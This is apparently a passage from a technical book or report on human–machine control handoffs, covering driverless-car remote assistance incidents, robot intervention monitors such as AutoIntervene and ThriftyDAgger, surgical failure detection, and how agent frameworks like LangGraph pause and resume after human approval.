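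One way to raise *h* is to make it easy to reject all the options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If "close the lid" takes one tap and "none of these" opens a form with six fields, the menu makes people more likely to close the lid. The robot can take the picture for the record automatically and ask for the explanation later.

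### Questions from driverless cars

The remote staff who respond to requests from Waymo's cars can give wrong answers. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, on one such case.

At 7:55 on the clear morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped with its red lights strobing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

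The car was right to stop, and the human answer undid that. The question also didn't make clear that one of its two answers would send the car into a place where children might be crossing. "Drive past this bus?" would have made that plain. A wrong "no" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would only cause a short wait. A designer could reasonably let one agent keep the car waiting but require two to release it, or have the car check again for stop arms before moving and refuse to go if it finds any.

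Before this happened, Waymo had recalled its software over school buses and finished updating the whole fleet in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road-safety regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked, because most of the incidents occurred after the fix. The regulator has not yet established the causes, but the Austin case shows that improving the car's software is not enough if a person's answer can overrule it.

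During the San Francisco power cut, the problem was slow answers, and a backlog of questions grows quickly. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per question, so together they answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 35 questions a minute, but if 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five minutes.

A preset continuation can also do harm when the system carries it out without asking a person. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and its preset response to those was to pull out of traffic. The following month, Cruise recalled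 the software so that its cars would stay stopped after a similar crash.

The "pull over" option assumes that nobody is under the car or in its way. The program inferred this from its classification of the collision. Standing still may block a lane and annoy other drivers, but it doesn't require knowing what is beneath the wheels, so it is the better default straight after an impact that the software may have misread.

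In the second case in the NTSB's findings, the same manoeuvre, pulling over, was a branch that a remote agent chose. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked and hit a student who had run into the road in Santa Monica, California. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. By then the student was off the road, so pulling over no longer relied on a guess about where the student was.

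### Signs that a menu is failing

When no option fits, people work around the menu. They choose the nearest entry and take control again seconds later, or repair something by hand before choosing, as the kidney robot's operators did when the gripper lost its hold. Frequent use of "none of these" is the clearest sign that an option is missing. A menu where nobody ever chooses that entry is also suspicious, because something unforeseen eventually happens on a real factory floor. The designer should count manual interventions at each branch point and add entries for those that recur, or let the machine compute a plan for the remaining cases.

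If the scene changes after the person chooses, the next action usually fails, and this happens more often after long waits. The kidney robot takes its picture before it asks for approval, so a supervisor who thinks for a minute approves a minute-old picture. That is harmless with hydrogel but perhaps not with a breathing, bleeding patient. Giving each answer an expiry time is a crude remedy that needs no new sensors. If the answer arrives too late, or the car or arm has moved since the question was asked, the machine discards the answer and asks again with a new picture.

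Routine approval is harder to spot. Approvals that take a fraction of a second are a bad sign, and so is an approval rate close to 100%, unless nearly all of the machine's suggestions are right. Slower approvals and a lower approval rate do not prove that people are paying attention. The surgeons in the gallbladder experiment rejected about 65 of 231 suggestions (28%), but they still accepted most of the wrong ones, and more than half of the suggestions they rejected were right.

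The designer therefore needs to know which answers were correct. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then checking how often a correct first decision became an incorrect final one. For the box robot, the person would state what is in the box before the menu shows what the camera has found. This slows every handback, so it may be better to do it for only a sample of handbacks. Another test is to plant wrong suggestions where the machine will refuse to carry them out, which measures *h* directly. The approval prompts of software agents have the same problem on a larger scale.

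If answers come too late, the longest waits are a better guide than the average, in which a few very long waits disappear among thousands of short ones. The number of machines that stopped for the same reason within a few minutes is also useful, because one answer could serve all of them. During the power cut, a single confirmation that the signals in a district were out would have replaced many of the questions that Waymo's staff received. A mistake in a shared answer would affect every car, so each car would still have to check its own junction before driving on.

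## Deciding when the machine may take control back

Even when many cars receive the same answer, each one has to check its own junction before it drives on. This entry check tests whether the machine may act again from the state a person has left. For the box robot, most of the check comes from the plan. The gripper must be empty, nobody may be within reach of the arm, and one of the six kernels must hold or be reachable by a repair. A learned policy has no such list of facts, so its designers usually test how closely the situation resembles the training data, or estimate how likely the policy is to succeed from there.

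The check can be wrong in two ways. It can pass a state that the machine can't handle, so that the machine takes control back too early and the person has to step in again or clear up the damage. It can also reject a state that the machine could have handled, which keeps the person occupied longer than necessary, perhaps while other machines wait for help.

A stricter check makes the machine less likely to resume when it would fail, but more likely to leave the person with work it could have done. The right setting depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the machine would fail with probability *x* if it resumed now, a failure would do harm *E*, and the person could remove the risk with extra work *W*, measured on the same scale as *E*. The machine should resume only if *x* is below *W*/*E*. If a failure wastes ten minutes and the extra work takes half a minute, the limit is 5%. If a failure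 could injure someone, the limit is so close to zero that the person should usually finish the task.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a robot computes a risk score between 0 and 1, calls a person above 0.5 and takes control back below 0.5. If the score wavers between 0.52 and 0.48, the robot repeatedly calls and dismisses the person. If it instead calls above 0.6 and takes control back only below 0.3, small changes no longer cause repeated transfers. This gap is called hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. The gap also makes the robot wait until the risk is well below the level at which it calls for help, so it is less likely to need the person again soon after it resumes.

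*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a gap of this kind with a robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. ("DAgger" refers to a family of methods that train a robot on a person's corrections.) An older method, SafeDAgger, used a trained classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount, and used that prediction both to call the person and to return control to the robot. LazyDAgger called the person by the same rule, but returned control only when the difference between the robot's proposed action and the person's actual action fell below a second, lower threshold.

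| Ten trials each | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth folded correctly | 2 | 8 |
| Changes of control, both directions | 53 | 21 |
| Actions by the person | 34 | 43 |

Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures were runs that reached the 15-action limit, which the team attributes to control returning to the robot too soon. LazyDAgger's two failures happened because the robot never requested help that it needed. With LazyDAgger, the person did nine more actions but went through 32 fewer changes of control. If one change takes as long as *L* actions, the person's total time, measured in actions, is 53*L* + 34 with SafeDAgger and 21*L* + 43 with LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger saves the person time when *L* is above about 0.28.

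The test changed the threshold and also replaced a prediction with the person's real action, so it cannot show how much the gap alone contributed. LazyDAgger's comparison also works only while the person steers the robot, because someone who puts B into the box by hand gives the robot no action to compare.

Later that year, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added an estimate of risk. The robot calls a person if the state is unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failing the task is high. It takes control back only when both

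‖*a*ᵣ − *a*ₕ‖² < δ and risk < β

hold, where *a*ᵣ is the action the robot would take and *a*ₕ the person's. The first condition shows that the robot is in familiar territory, where the risk estimate is worth trusting. The designer sets one number, the share of time in which the robot may ask for help, and the software derives the thresholds from past runs. With a share of 1%, the robot calls when the risk exceeds 99% of past values, but returns only when it falls below the median.

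In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 57 when the person chose when to step in and out. However, interventions during training were longer, with the person performing about 44 actions per run, compared with 13 for LazyDAgger.

A waiting period can also prevent rapid switching. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot's learned policy calls on a more capable AI model when at least four of its last five help scores exceed a threshold. Calls are normally at least six scores apart, but a very high score overrides the wait so that the policy can get help if something goes badly wrong just after a handback.

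### AutoIntervene: comparing the robot's proposal with successful runs

Another drawback of comparing the robot's action with the person's is that two competent ways of doing a job can differ at every moment. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) instead compares the robot's proposed action with successful runs. The robot in the study has two arms and three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist. The operator steers by moving a second pair of arms, which the robot copies. While the policy is in control, this second pair moves along with the robot, so the operator can take over without first matching its pose.

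The policy proposes its next 100 movements at a time. The monitor examines the first 40, about 1.3 seconds of motion, in four steps.

1. Before the robot starts work, the software builds a memory from all the runs that trained the policy. Each moment of each run becomes an entry, with a numerical summary of the three camera images and the 40 movements that followed.
2. During the task, the monitor finds the 16 entries whose images most resemble the current ones. It computes the similarity for each camera and keeps the lowest of the three, so a good match from overhead cannot hide a mismatch at one wrist.
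3. For each arm, it measures the distance ‖(*A* − *A*ₘ)/σ‖ between the proposed movements *A* and the movements *A*ₘ stored in each entry, where σ is the usual spread of each command. It averages the three smallest distances. The average for the worse arm is the action-risk score.
4. The average image similarity of those same three entries is the visual-support score.

The monitor accepts a proposal if visual support is high enough and action risk, averaged over the last five evaluations, is low enough. It needs both scores because a scene can look the same at two points in a task that require different movements.

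The search in step 2 depends on who is in control. While the policy is running, the monitor searches only short stretches of 16 stored runs, just ahead of the robot's current place in the task. These stretches can only move forward, which prevents a match from the wrong phase. While the person is in control, the policy keeps producing proposals in the background, and the monitor searches the entire memory because the person may have completed several steps. The robot can then resume at any phase that the memory contains.

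If the person has packed both B and C and A is still in place, the box robot's camera images should match the demonstrations at the moments just before the lid closes. If the policy also proposes to close the lid, it gets control back there. The search does the same job as testing every kernel of a triangle table, but it checks for resemblance instead of facts. No demonstration shows B and C inside and A on the table, so in that state the scores should keep the person in control until A is back. A planner could have found that repair itself. However, one small missing object may hardly change the image summary, in which case the robot would get control back anyway.

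Tang and Zhi trained the policy on 30 of the 36 demonstrations for each task and used the other six to set the thresholds. They scored every moment of these six with both the narrow search and the full one, because the two searches give different scores for the same moment. While the policy is in control, a proposal counts as acceptable unless its visual support or its action risk is in the worst 5% of those scores. For a handback, the cutoff is the worst 30% on each.

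In a normal run, 90 to 95% of moments therefore pass the test for the machine to keep control, but only 40 to 70% pass the test for it to take control back. This difference is the hysteresis gap. Each transfer also requires two consecutive results in its favor. The monitor evaluates 30 times a second while the person is in control, so two acceptances can occur within a tenth of a second. That may be enough warning for a remote operator, but someone whose hands are near the gripper would need more.

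### Nine tasks, and a test of the handoff itself

Tang and Zhi first used the interventions as training data. In each round, they retrained the policy on the segments that the operator controlled in five successful runs per task. In the comparison group, the operator decided when to take over and when to hand back. The table gives results for seven tasks after two rounds. Each success rate is based on 25 unassisted runs.

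| Task | Success before | Manual switching | Operator time | AutoIntervene | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg disassembly | 16% | 56% | 287 s | 72% | 127 s |
| Potato transfer | 44% | 80% | 74 s | 76% | 50 s |
| Towel folding | 56% | 100% | 145 s | 96% | 140 s |
| Towel bagging | 24% | 36% | 267 s | 60% | 171 s |
| Lidded box packing | 8% | 92% | 247 s | 100% | 130 s |
| Plant sorting | 24% | 56% | 157 s | 72% | 129 s |
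| Towel box packing | 44% | 60% | 83 s | 84% | 112 s |
| Average | 30.9% | 68.6% | 180 s | 80.0% | 123 s |

On average, automatic switching succeeded more often than manual switching and took about a third less operator time. Manual switching did better on two tasks, by one run in 25. Recording ten extra complete demonstrations per task, which took about 466 seconds, raised the average success rate only to 56%. The team did not try manual switching on the remaining two tasks, which were longer. On those, three rounds of AutoIntervene raised the success rate from 28% to 88% for packing two towels in a box, and from 8% to 48% for bagging towels and a cable.

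Tang and Zhi's explanation is that people hand back late, so their segments include work the policy could already do, which dilutes the useful corrections. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The success rates come from retrained robots working alone, so they are evidence about training data and operator time, but they don't measure how often handbacks went wrong.

A second experiment measured that directly, during the lid-opening step of the box task. In ten runs per method, the team moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp would fail. To count as correct, a takeover had to come no later than three seconds after the failed grasp, and a handback had to come after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. The team also counted needless takeovers in ten undisturbed runs. A run ended when the robot finished, after 60 seconds, or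 after five cycles of takeover and handback.

The team adapted two earlier monitors, LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger, to its robot. RND-DAgger, from *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024), uses a single threshold on how unfamiliar a state is. After a takeover, it returns control to the robot once the state has looked familiar for a set number of evaluations, here 5 or 30.

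| Method | Needed takeovers made | Takeovers that were correct | Needed handbacks made | Handbacks that were correct | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | none made | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, 5 | 80% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, 30 | 80% | 16% | 75% | 12% | 90% |
| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0% | none made | none possible | none made | 0% |
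| AutoIntervene without action risk | 90% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 0% |

RND-DAgger's figures are consistent with 50 takeovers in the ten disturbed runs, eight of them correct. The limit of five cycles per run allowed at most 50, so control must have gone back and forth until the limit in every run. A longer wait made some handbacks correct but did not stop the switching, because the same threshold still applied to leaving the person's control and returning to it.

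LazyDAgger never returned control to the policy, because the operator's movements stayed too different from those the policy proposed. It had done much better with the cloth, probably because each action there was a single pick and pull, which is easier to match than a continuous movement of two arms.

The last two rows each remove one score. Without visual support, the monitor missed the moved box every time, since the proposed movements still looked normal. Without action risk, it made nine takeovers, but only five of the nine handbacks were correct, because the scene looked right again before the policy was proposing the right movement.

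AutoIntervene's perfect scores come from one step of one task, and ten runs could easily miss an error that occurs once in twenty handbacks. The operator always put the box back where it was in the demonstrations. Nobody opened the lid by hand or packed an object before handing back control, although the full search is designed for those cases.

A person who finishes a step also tends to leave the robot at the boundary between two phases, where a learned policy is often uncertain for harmless reasons. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that allows for this. The policy blends five sets of movements, one for each phase of pushing a cube along a shelf. An even blend of phases 0 and 1 is a normal transition, while an equally uncertain blend of phases 0 and 4 is a sign of trouble. The monitor tolerates a normal transition for up to 1.5 seconds and calls a person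 if the other kind of blend persists. Policies trained on the resulting corrections succeeded in 84% and 78% of runs on two tasks, 22 and 26 percentage points more than policies trained using the same signal without the allowance. In that system the person finishes the run, so the allowance has not been part of an entry check, but without it such a check would keep people in control too long at every phase boundary.

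### Bringing the world back to a familiar state

If the state a person leaves resembles nothing in the training data, the person can change it until it resembles something there. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is built around this approach. Its failure detector compares the run so far with every demonstration and raises an alarm when even the closest one is too far away. The arm then moves back to the last moment when the distance to the closest demonstration was at most a fifth of its value at the alarm, while people restore the scene. For example, after an alarm at 0.50, the arm returns to the last moment at 0.10 or less. An operator then does the difficult part, and the run continues.

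Rewinding is useful because even a skilled operator cannot correct some failures. If the robot knocks over a cup of marbles, steering the arm better will not help until somebody collects them. Over three rounds on four tasks, the success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain of Sirius, an earlier method that requires constant supervision. The two systems differ in several ways, but when Yu and colleagues trained policies without rewinding, the gains were noticeably smaller.

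Rewinding takes more of people's time at first. ARMADA needed more human intervention than Sirius in the first round, and less only as the policy improved. Rewinding also requires someone to be there to reset the scene, which is impossible if the glue has set. The arm should not move while someone's hands are among the marbles, and *HELP* prevents this by locking the robot in a suspended state while a worker on the floor resets the scene.

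In *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026), the robot returns to an earlier checkpoint without human help. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model chooses checkpoints from the demonstrations where the task can easily resume, such as just after a grasp closes. During the task, the software tracks which checkpoint the scene most resembles. It detects failure by comparing each new plan with the plan from one step earlier, because a sudden disagreement suggests that something unexpected has happened. After a failure, the arms return to their recorded position at the matching checkpoint, and the software deletes the queued movements and restarts the policy.

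To test this, an operator nudged objects or reopened drawers until a step visibly failed, then stopped. The robot never gave up control, so the result is only indirect evidence about handbacks, but the operator did leave the objects in a changed state. The averages below are for six tasks with 20 runs each.

| Recovery method | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Back to a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
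| Back to a checkpoint, with a different failure detector | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Back only until the alarm stops | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Where the robot resumed mattered much more than which detector triggered the return. When the robot went back only far enough to stop the alarm, it was still on the path that had led to the failure. This is another case of the machine taking control back too early.

However, recovery returns only the arms to their earlier position. If the person has packed B and C and knocked A out, moving the arms back to where they were after packing A does not put A in the box. The tracker can switch to an earlier checkpoint when the scene itself has gone back, as when somebody reopens a drawer, but no checkpoint matches a box that holds B and C without A. Zheng and colleagues list checking the scene before recovery as future work. The arms also return by a direct route, which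 was safe in an empty workspace but may not be when a person has just been working there.

The operator can also be the one who returns the robot to a familiar state. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave operators two rules for collecting training data. They had to bring the robot back to a familiar state before completing the step that went wrong, and end the run as soon as the intervention was over. To show operators which states are familiar, the software overlays the camera picture with a heatmap of where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.

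The first rule works because going back needs less precision than going forward. The robot can start from many positions of the shirt on the table, but the shirt hangs correctly on the hanger in very few. With five hours of data, the policy hung a shirt in 78.3% of trials, while an earlier project with a similar task had reached 75% with about 89 hours. The second rule exists because later steps would start from states that the person and the policy had produced together, which the policy might never reach by itself. In a simulated assembly task, ending early gave better results than letting the policy carry on, for the same amount of data.

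RaC therefore has no handback for a designer to copy, but its first rule would be useful in one. If the operator moves the gripper to its usual position before handing back control, the entry check is easier to pass. The AI model that takes over in *Body and Soul* has similar instructions to place the robot where the target is visible and within reach, keep hold of any object already in the gripper, and repeat the instruction for the current part of the task. After the normal policy has made a few movements, the model checks for progress. This trial can catch a handback that the entry check should have refused, as long as the first few movements can do no harm.

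### Early warnings in surgical tissue handling

Detecting failure early is important in surgery because damage such as torn tissue often cannot be undone. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot that grips a piece of tissue and pulls it into a target shape. Five neural networks, identical except for their random starting values, each predict the next movement. The robot carries out the average of the five predictions, and their spread measures the networks' uncertainty.

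The change in the spread among the five networks after the first movement distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, which the spread alone did not. In successful runs the networks quickly came to agree, so the team set a minimum drop in the spread for position and another for rotation. If the spread falls by less, the robot stops and a person finishes the task by remote control.

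Across 40 trials on chicken and beef, the robot would have failed alone in 21.

| Rule for calling a person | Failures missed (of 21) | Needless calls (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 8 |
| Either | 1 | 9 |

With the position rule, the robot and person together succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. Thompson and colleagues also consider needless calls a safety problem, because a surgeon distracted by one robot may miss a failure elsewhere. The thresholds did not always carry over to other tasks. On a two-armed task, the position rule called a person in seven of ten trials, though only one trial required it, while the rotation rule made no mistakes.

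The robot in these trials never took control back. Thompson and colleagues plan to study handovers in both directions, including when people feel confident enough to return control to the robot. Their signal would be awkward for checking whether the robot should take over, because it exists only after the robot has started pulling on the tissue. A very small first movement might be acceptable, but nobody has shown that it would produce a usable signal.

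### Who may start a handback

In most of these systems, either the person or the machine alone starts the handback. A third arrangement requires both to agree.

| Who starts it | Main risk of returning too early | Main risk of keeping the person too long |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Misjudges what the machine can do | Plays safe, or is slow to let go |
| Machine | Resumes while the person is still busy | Scores never pass |
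| Either | Both of the above | Smallest, since one is enough |
| Both must agree | Smallest, since both must be wrong | Machine refuses a state that is fine |

When the person starts the handback, they have to predict how the machine will behave afterwards. *Res-HIL* (2026) has its operators release control once the robot is back in a recoverable state, which leaves the whole entry check to their judgement. The design of the controls matters too. On RaC's handheld controller, the operator holds a side button to steer, and releasing it returns control to the policy, so dropping the controller would start the robot. By contrast, the bone-cutting arm described earlier follows its path only while the surgeon keeps the trigger pressed. *I3L* lies in between, because on one of its robots the person's commands stay in force briefly after release, which leaves a moment to change one's mind.

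When the machine starts the transfer back, one person can look after several robots. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots that threaded rings. When the participants watched all three and chose when to step in and out, the robots completed 5.1 tasks per session on average. When ThriftyDAgger determined the timing of both transfers, they completed 9.2, and the participants played a memory game in between. But the simulation posed no risk of injury. On a real packing line, the person might be about to take a cracked A out of the box when the scores pass, and the robot would close the lid on it or on their fingers.

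Letting either the person or the machine start a handback shortens waits but combines the risks of both methods. Requiring both to agree suits machines that work near people. The person signals that they have finished and are clear, and the machine then runs its entry check and moves only if the state passes. The bone-cutting arm uses its trigger as the signal and its target region as the check.

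A machine that refuses to take control back needs to give the person a way to continue and a reason as specific as the notes on the box robot's menu, because "confidence too low" doesn't tell the person what to fix. If the person is sure that the machine is wrong, an override can be reasonable for a reversible action, such as closing a lid that opens again, with the first movement at reduced speed. If the next action is irreversible, it is safer to let the person do that step by hand and offer the machine the step after it.

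## Pausing and continuing software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as clicking a button, editing a file or sending a payment. Such a program can wait more easily than a robot or a car because it drops nothing and blocks no traffic while stopped, so almost any point between two actions can serve as a holding state. Problems arise when the program continues, because a sent e-mail can't be unsent and a bank will normally treat a repeated payment as a new one.

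### Storing a checkpoint and waiting for an answer

LangGraph is LangChain's open-source framework for building agents as a graph of steps, called nodes, that share a record of the task. Its documentation describes how a run pauses for a person.

1. A node calls a function named "interrupt" and passes it whatever the person needs to see.
2. The framework stores a checkpoint under an identifier for this run.
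3. The run stops and can wait indefinitely.
4. The person answers, and the application starts the graph again with the same identifier and the answer.
5. The framework loads the checkpoint, and the answer becomes the return value of the interrupt call, as if the function had merely taken a long time.

An approval gate pauses an agent so that a person can choose between predefined branches. In an example from *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether a company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. The agent drafts an answer and scores its risk. If the risk is low, the program finalises the answer. If it is high, the program pauses and shows a reviewer the draft, the risk level and the relevant policy passages. The reviewer approves or refuses and can add feedback, which the program applies before it records the decision.

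Pearson and colleagues also write that a high-risk case can never finish without the checkpoint, because there is no stored run to return to. They add that without the gate, the run can end with the status "completed" and a decision the reviewer would have refused.

A person can also do part of the work themselves. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that works in a browser tab. The user can press "Take over task" at any time, do some steps by hand, and press "Give back task". The agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. For sending a message, submitting a form or changing the user's data, it aims to ask only for confirmation. The agent therefore uses both designs, depending on the type of action. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2026), the guide to a service that automates browser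 work, also lists both, as "human approval" and "UI takeover".

Approvals are simpler to handle than takeovers because the rest of the program's record should still be correct afterwards. During a takeover, a person may change the basket, leave a form half-completed or rewrite files, so the record may no longer be accurate. Even after an approval, the code that continues the run can still go wrong.

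### What "resume" can mean in code

Suppose a single node in a hotel-booking agent charges a $50 deposit, asks the user "Book the non-refundable room?", and then makes the booking. The user answers yes the next morning.

LangChain warns that a resumed node starts again from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs a second time. If a node charges a $50 deposit and then pauses to ask the user to confirm a booking, it charges another $50 when the user says yes, and the customer pays $100 for one booking. Each further question in the same node adds another charge, so *n* questions after the payment lead to *n* + 1 payments, even if the user answers every question correctly.

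Frameworks use the word "resume" for at least three different behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the program does after the "yes" | Deposits charged | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole step | Runs the node again from its first line | 2 | Everything before the pause is harmless to repeat |
| Skip finished work | Starts at the first unfinished step | 1 | The deposit has a step and a checkpoint of its own |
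| Replay stored results | Runs the code again, but takes the deposit's receipt from the record instead of charging the card | 1 | The code makes the same calls in the same order |

Repeating the whole step can redo finished work, just as the history state sent the box robot back for an object somebody had already packed. Replaying a log avoids this but works poorly with language models. If the model picks a different hotel on the second run, the stored receipt belongs to the wrong booking. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) gives this as the reason agent frameworks chose to store snapshots of their state instead of replaying a log.

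A repeated step may run with different input. CloudWeGo's *Eino* documents a mechanism, used before version 0.7 of the framework, that reruns an interrupted node with a zero value in place of its original input unless the developer saved that input. Without the saved input, a node that had received the deposit amount would rerun with an amount of zero.

The simplest fix is to move the payment after the question. If the payment has to come first, the developer can put it in its own node and put the pause and everything after it in the next node. On LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers complained that splitting nodes felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". They had found an internal flag that is true when a node resumes, but also when the framework retries a failed node. A node that skipped the payment whenever the flag was true could therefore skip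 a payment that had never gone through.

Splitting the node still leaves a gap, because the payment and the checkpoint are separate operations and the program can crash between them. When Khan killed a test program just after an outside action and before the framework had recorded it, the action happened again on every resume. An idempotency key, a unique label sent with the payment, closes the gap. If the payment service has already processed that label, it returns the old receipt instead of charging again. The program has to derive the key from something that stays the same, such as the run's identifier and the name of the step, because the service can't recognise a repeat that arrives with a new key.

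### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan, an independent researcher, published *Resume Means Resume* in August 2026 after finding that three frameworks documented incompatible rules for resuming a run. According to its documentation, CrewAI restored a run without repeating completed work. LlamaIndex Workflows required developers to make any work before a wait safe to repeat. LangGraph stored the results of completed tasks and reused them. A developer who moves the hotel agent from one framework to another gets no warning that the deposit could now be paid twice.

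Khan proposed six properties that any framework should have. In terms of the hotel agent, they are:

- **Prefix continuation.** The run continues from the last recorded state, or from a state that the program has recomputed from the record and that matches it.
- **Effect exactly-once.** However often the run stops and starts, it charges the deposit no more than once.
- **Fork determinism.** If the user deliberately goes back to an old question and gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer.
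- **Checkpoint validity.** The framework refuses to store a malformed record.
- **Consume-once.** A question accepts one answer, and a second delivery of that answer does nothing.
- **Recovery determinism.** Given the same stored record, the framework always makes the same choice about what to skip and what to repeat.

A framework that never continued any run would satisfy all six, so Khan added a requirement that runs eventually finish.

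Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict when a program asks whether to book a hotel room and receives a second "yes". The network may have delivered the first message twice, and then the program should ignore the duplicate. Or the user may want to go back and book a second room, and then the program should act on the message. Khan proved that no program can handle both cases correctly if the message carries nothing to distinguish them. Giving the sender a way to mark a deliberate new branch solves the problem.

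Khan then tested five frameworks in the versions current in July 2026. Most tests used plain code without a language model to keep chance from affecting the results, and they counted outside actions separately from the framework's own record.

| Framework | Main results |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Did not repeat finished steps after a pause, but repeated them after a crash; ignored a changed answer to an old question; stored malformed data without an error |
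| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passed when the question and the answer had separate steps; with its built-in wait function, repeated the code before the wait, as documented |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated finished work, in one case against its own documentation |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeated nothing, but could not restore a run that had crashed inside a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated nothing when restored twice; rejected altered state with an error |

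The CrewAI test shows why the separate count was necessary. One method finished, the next failed, and Khan restored the run from its checkpoint. The first method then ran again, but the framework's own total was still 11, the correct value, because the framework had rebuilt its state from the starting values. If the method had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the developer's records looked right.

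LangGraph could also do harm when a user goes back to change an answer, because it may repeat the action the user first approved. Khan answered a pause with "true", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "false", but the program returned the result for "true" both times. When a language-model agent ran the same test, the edited decision triggered the approved action again with the old value in all 40 runs on each of two Claude models.

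### One approval, sixteen actions

LangGraph passed the simple test of consume-once: delivering the answer a second time after a run had finished did nothing. Khan then had two processes deliver the same approval at the same moment. The approved action happened twice in all ten repetitions on each of two databases, and neither process reported an error. Afterwards the framework's record showed a single branch. With sixteen processes at once, one approval led to sixteen actions, again in all ten repetitions on both databases. Across 720 runs with varying numbers of processes and small delays, the action happened 3,970 times instead of 720.

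This happens because LangGraph does not durably record that somebody has answered the question until the approved step has finished, so any process that loads the checkpoint before then finds the question still open. The action can therefore be repeated for about as long as the step takes. When Khan made the approved step take two seconds and spread four processes over up to one second, all four acted. When the step took almost no time, the same spread produced an average of about 1.1 actions. If a payment service takes 20 seconds to respond, a second delivery of the answer within that time can pay again. A double click could cause this, as could a server that retries a slow request.

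Khan's first repair failed because it checked for a duplicate when the framework stored the answer, and by then the second process had already acted. The repair that worked checks when a process reads the checkpoint. The first process to read it enters a claim in the shared database, which allows only one claim per question, and the others get an error before they run anything. With this gate, the action happened exactly once in each of the ten repetitions on both databases. The gate is off by default because LangGraph uses the same call to continue a paused run and to look at one. With the gate on, a dashboard that displays the pending question would use up the approval unless the caller marks the read as an inspection.

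Khan tested this race only on LangGraph. The tests show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Because Khan distributes the repair, the results would be worth replicating independently. An idempotency key derived from the run and the question would help here too, because all sixteen payments would carry the same key.

Killing the process while it waited for a person did no harm in any of the three frameworks where Khan could test this. Khan also ran the hotel-like workload on DBOS, an engine built for programs that must survive crashes. DBOS passed every test in that comparison, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer.

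### What a browser agent sees during a takeover

An approval gate fails when the program repeats or loses something. After a person takes over, a browser agent must also work out what they did, which it may not have seen. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, for a product since withdrawn, explains that the software captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, to protect passwords and other private data. When the user handed back control, the agent tried to continue from the earlier state of the work, but sometimes it had to set up the run again or ask the user again.

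Kortenkamp and colleagues' space-station robot kept its monitors running while a person worked, but this browser agent deliberately switched its monitors off, so it depended on what it could find afterwards. For example, the agent might put two nights at a hotel in the basket and ask the user to sign in. If the user signs in, changes the stay to three nights and corrects the billing address on another page, a new screenshot of the basket will show three nights, but not the new address or whether the user meant to change the stay.

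The replacement product limits what the user takes over in the most common case, signing in. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at a sign-in page and shows a secure form. The user name and password go directly to the remote browser, and the model does not see them. The agent then has to deal with only one change, which is that the session is signed in. If the agent gets stuck on something else, it asks the user to take over the whole browser through a link.

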